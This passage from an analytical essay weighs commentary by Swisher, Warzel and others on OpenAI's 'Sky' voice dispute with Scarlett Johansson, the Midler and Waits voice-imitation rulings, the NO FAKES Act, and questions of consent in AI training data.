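But people had other reasons to believe this accusation. Johansson made the complaint herself, the voices were alike, and Altman had posted the title of her film. Someone with no opinion of technology companies could have found that convincing. Swisher couldn't measure how much distrust contributed, because she had no comparison with the same accusation against a company that people liked. The cloning claim did persist after The Washington Post's report, which gives her some support, though corrections often reach fewer people than the original story.

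The accusation is much weaker evidence that technology companies really do take what they want. If it was false, it isn't an example of them doing so. Its wide acceptance doesn't support the claim either, because people who had heard about the copyright lawsuits would have found it believable whether or not it was true. Their suspicion may be well founded, but then the evidence is the conduct behind those lawsuits, and adding the public's reaction to Sky counts that conduct twice.

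If OpenAI's account is right, the company seems to have respected consent in the casting. It advertised for actors, paid them and let them withdraw. It asked Johansson too, and as far as anyone knows it didn't use her recordings after she refused. Altman did use her film to draw attention to the product without her agreement, but that was a much smaller liberty than using her recordings would have been.

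Swisher got better evidence from other parts of her interview with Murati. She played a question from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who asked how OpenAI reconciled its demand for human-made data with the rights of the people who owned it. Murati spoke at length about how models learn and how OpenAI guides their behaviour, but she didn't address ownership. She had already said that the company trained on publicly available data, material from its deals with publishers, and data from paid workers and from users who allowed it. "Publicly available" means only that OpenAI could access the material, so the people who made it may never have agreed to its use.

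In March, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal had asked Murati whether OpenAI trained Sora on videos from YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, and Murati had said she didn't know. When Swisher asked whether she ought to know, Murati repeated the broad categories of data and said the specific sources were a trade secret. She added that OpenAI was building a tool to identify creators' material and experimenting with ways to pay them.

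AI companies generally argue that the law lets them train on public material without permission, so this exchange doesn't prove theft. But it suggests that OpenAI used work without asking everyone who made it, and Murati would not say whose work it was. This fits Swisher's charge of "stealing everything from us" much better than anything in the casting of Sky does.

### Warzel's bolder version

Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, took the argument further in *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (2024), calling the dispute "a tidy microcosm of the raw deal at the center of generative AI". He argued that AI companies scrape people's work, generally without consent, and dodge questions about where their data came from. He said they also imply that the superintelligence they hope to build is too important for copyright to hinder.

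To illustrate the attitude, Warzel quoted Jeff Wu, an OpenAI engineer, who had said on video that it was "kind of deeply unfair" that a group of people could build AI and take everyone's jobs. He also spoke to a technology executive who compared publishers' licensing deals to a hostage situation. In this view, publishers expect AI companies to scrape their sites anyway, so they take whatever fee they can get.

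Swisher was explaining how the public reacted, but Warzel was explaining how OpenAI thinks, so his argument depended on the company having actually overridden Johansson's refusal. He published on 21 May, a day before The Washington Post's report. He wrote that the accusations would validate people's suspicions only "if true", but still concluded that OpenAI would naturally go ahead, "consent be damned". Without the accusation, his case rests on training data, where it was already strong.

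He was more tentative in an NPR interview the same week, *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy*, saying only that the company had "perhaps" gone ahead anyway. He thought the story had alarmed people because Johansson was powerful, and they might wonder what a company that would do this to her would do to "little old me".

The worry is understandable, but Johansson's position was far better than that of most writers and illustrators. Altman asked her in advance. She could hear the result and object to it, and OpenAI withdrew the voice within a week of the demonstration. People whose work is in a training set usually get no request, can't easily find out that a company used it, and have little hope of getting it removed. The dispute is a poor microcosm of generative AI because it leaves out most of what creators complain about.

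Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2024), wrote in *ScarJo-OpenAI fight focuses the AI safety debate* that the core issue "only tangentially concerns AI", because a real actress had supplied the voice. He still expected the dispute to make intellectual property a more prominent concern than human extinction, and to help the more than 420 AI bills then before state legislatures.

In Albergotti's simple account, OpenAI asked, Johansson said no, and OpenAI did it anyway, though he noted that the company denied doing so on purpose. Swisher liked the Ursula comparison because it was just as simple. That simplicity is the least accurate part of the story. OpenAI had already recorded Sky when Altman first asked Johansson, so the actual order of events doesn't fit the comparison well.

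### Midler, Waits and deliberate imitation

Swisher told Pivot listeners that any lawsuit would rely on the right of publicity and would not necessarily be about copyright. In some US states, that right lets people control the commercial use of their voice, and she cited a case brought by the singer Bette Midler. She thought Johansson might sue. Johansson had sued Disney in 2021 over the streaming release of *Black Widow*, and Swisher called her a woman who "does not back down".

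*Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out the facts of Midler's case. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original singers of popular seventies songs for a series of commercials. It called Midler's manager, who asked whether this was a commercial and said they weren't interested. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". Many of Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing in the commercial.

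The agency had a licence for the song, and nobody can copyright a voice. California's statute on the use of a person's voice didn't help Midler either, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But the judges held that a company commits a wrong under the state's common law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. They did not hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. Midler later won $400,000 from the agency, and the Supreme Court let the award stand in March 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

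Later that year the Ninth Circuit's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992) reaffirmed the rule. Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, had a public policy of refusing commercials. Frito-Lay's agency modelled a radio advertisement for Doritos on his song "Step Right Up". The agency auditioned Stephen Carter, who had perfected an imitation of Waits over ten years of performing his songs. The musical director warned Carter that he probably sounded too much like Waits to get the job. A producer asked Carter to tone down the imitation and recorded another singer as a precaution, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's version. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the use of his voice, and the appeals court upheld both.

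The trial judge had told the jurors that people familiar with Waits's voice had to believe he was performing, and that it wasn't enough for listeners to be reminded of him or to think the singer sounded like him. Swisher's remark about "robot ladies" would help OpenAI, since a warm and slightly flirty delivery is a style, and the rule protects only a voice. Johansson could answer that her friends couldn't tell Sky's voice from hers.

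The requirement of deliberate imitation protects people like the actress behind Sky. Voices can resemble one another by chance, and without this requirement a famous performer could stop an unknown one from working in her natural voice. Hedwig and Carter were both imitating someone, but Sky's actress says she was not. When Altman said, in the statement that Fortune carried, that Sky was "never intended to resemble" Johansson, he was also denying the deliberate imitation that Johansson would have to prove.

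Neither decision quite settles what should happen if a company picks someone's natural voice because it sounds like a celebrity's. A court might treat the company's choice as deliberate imitation, but Johansson would still need evidence of why OpenAI chose the Sky voice.

### The "smoking gun"

Swisher saw this difficulty, and the only "smoking gun" she knew of was Altman's post. Midler and Waits could cite what the agencies did before the advertisements ran. Altman's post is evidence of what he was thinking in May 2024, but very weak evidence of what the casting team wanted a year earlier.

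Altman's requests to Johansson would matter in a lawsuit too. In Midler's case, the judges asked why the agency, Young & Rubicam, had tried to hire her if her voice had no value to it. A lawyer could ask the same about Altman. But Young & Rubicam looked for a soundalike after Midler's manager refused, whereas OpenAI had recorded Sky before Altman called Johansson.

OpenAI's dates help it less with the version of Sky that people heard in the demonstration. The company's voice actors did more work for GPT-4o after Johansson's first refusal, and GPT-4o's playful delivery was what reminded so many people of *Her*. If anyone told the actress in those sessions to sound more like Samantha, the case would look much more like Midler's. No evidence of such an instruction has emerged, but Johansson's lawyers would have had good reason to ask about it.

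Waits also sued under a federal law against false endorsement, and on that claim the jury could consider his style as well as his voice. A similar claim might have suited Johansson better. It would have depended on whether the public thought she had endorsed ChatGPT. Altman's post didn't name her, but it is more relevant to that question than to the casting.

The United States still has no general federal right in a person's voice, so protection depends mainly on state law. The NO FAKES Act would create one, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026, as McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote, citing free speech concerns, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*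 (2026).

The bill covers realistic computer-generated recreations of a specific person, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association. Sky was computer-generated, but OpenAI said it recreated the voice of an actress who had agreed to the work. Johansson would therefore have had to show that it recreated her own voice. Swisher raised a much clearer case when she suggested to Murati that people could use Sora to make pornography featuring Johansson.

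### Swisher's own work

Swisher had dealt with copies of a sort herself. In an interview with Semafor (2024) that March, Ben Smith told her that he had searched Amazon for her memoir and also found several biographies of her, including one by a supposed author who had produced four biographies that month. Swisher had realised that generative AI had written them. One cover showed a more glamorous version of her, with earrings and too much makeup. She compared the books to fake Gucci being sold inside the store instead of on the street. She wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, "You're stealing my IP!", and the company began removing the books.

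Swisher's anger was understandable, but her legal claim was imprecise. Anyone may write a biography of a public figure without permission, and the facts of Swisher's life aren't her intellectual property. She would have had a better case if the books copied her writing or if the covers misled buyers into thinking she had approved them. She used "stealing" much as Johansson's supporters did, to mean making money from someone's identity without asking. Like Johansson, she got quick results because of who she was. She said Amazon was taking the books down "for me", but that the problem was still "all over Amazon".

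She was firmer about her podcast, which Vox Media's deal with OpenAI didn't cover. OpenAI had also signed News Corp and The Atlantic by then, and Swisher described the agreements to Murati as "three potential lawsuits". She asked how Murati would persuade her to license the podcast, and added, "I don't want anyone else to have it, including you." Murati talked about giving ChatGPT's users accurate news and finding ways to compensate publishers, but neither gave Swisher a particular reason to change her mind.

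Swisher didn't object to other people selling. On Pivot she had said that the News Corp agreement set a price for similar businesses, and she told Murati that a lawsuit is "a negotiation in a way". Her refusal fits her criticism of Altman, since asking for consent means little unless the other person can turn down even a good offer. But she could refuse because she owned the show, whereas publishers normally own their staff writers' articles and can license them without asking the writers.

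Even Swisher may not be able to keep her words out of a model by withholding a licence. Machine-made transcripts of her podcasts are online for anyone to read, and Murati listed publicly available data first among the sources of training data.
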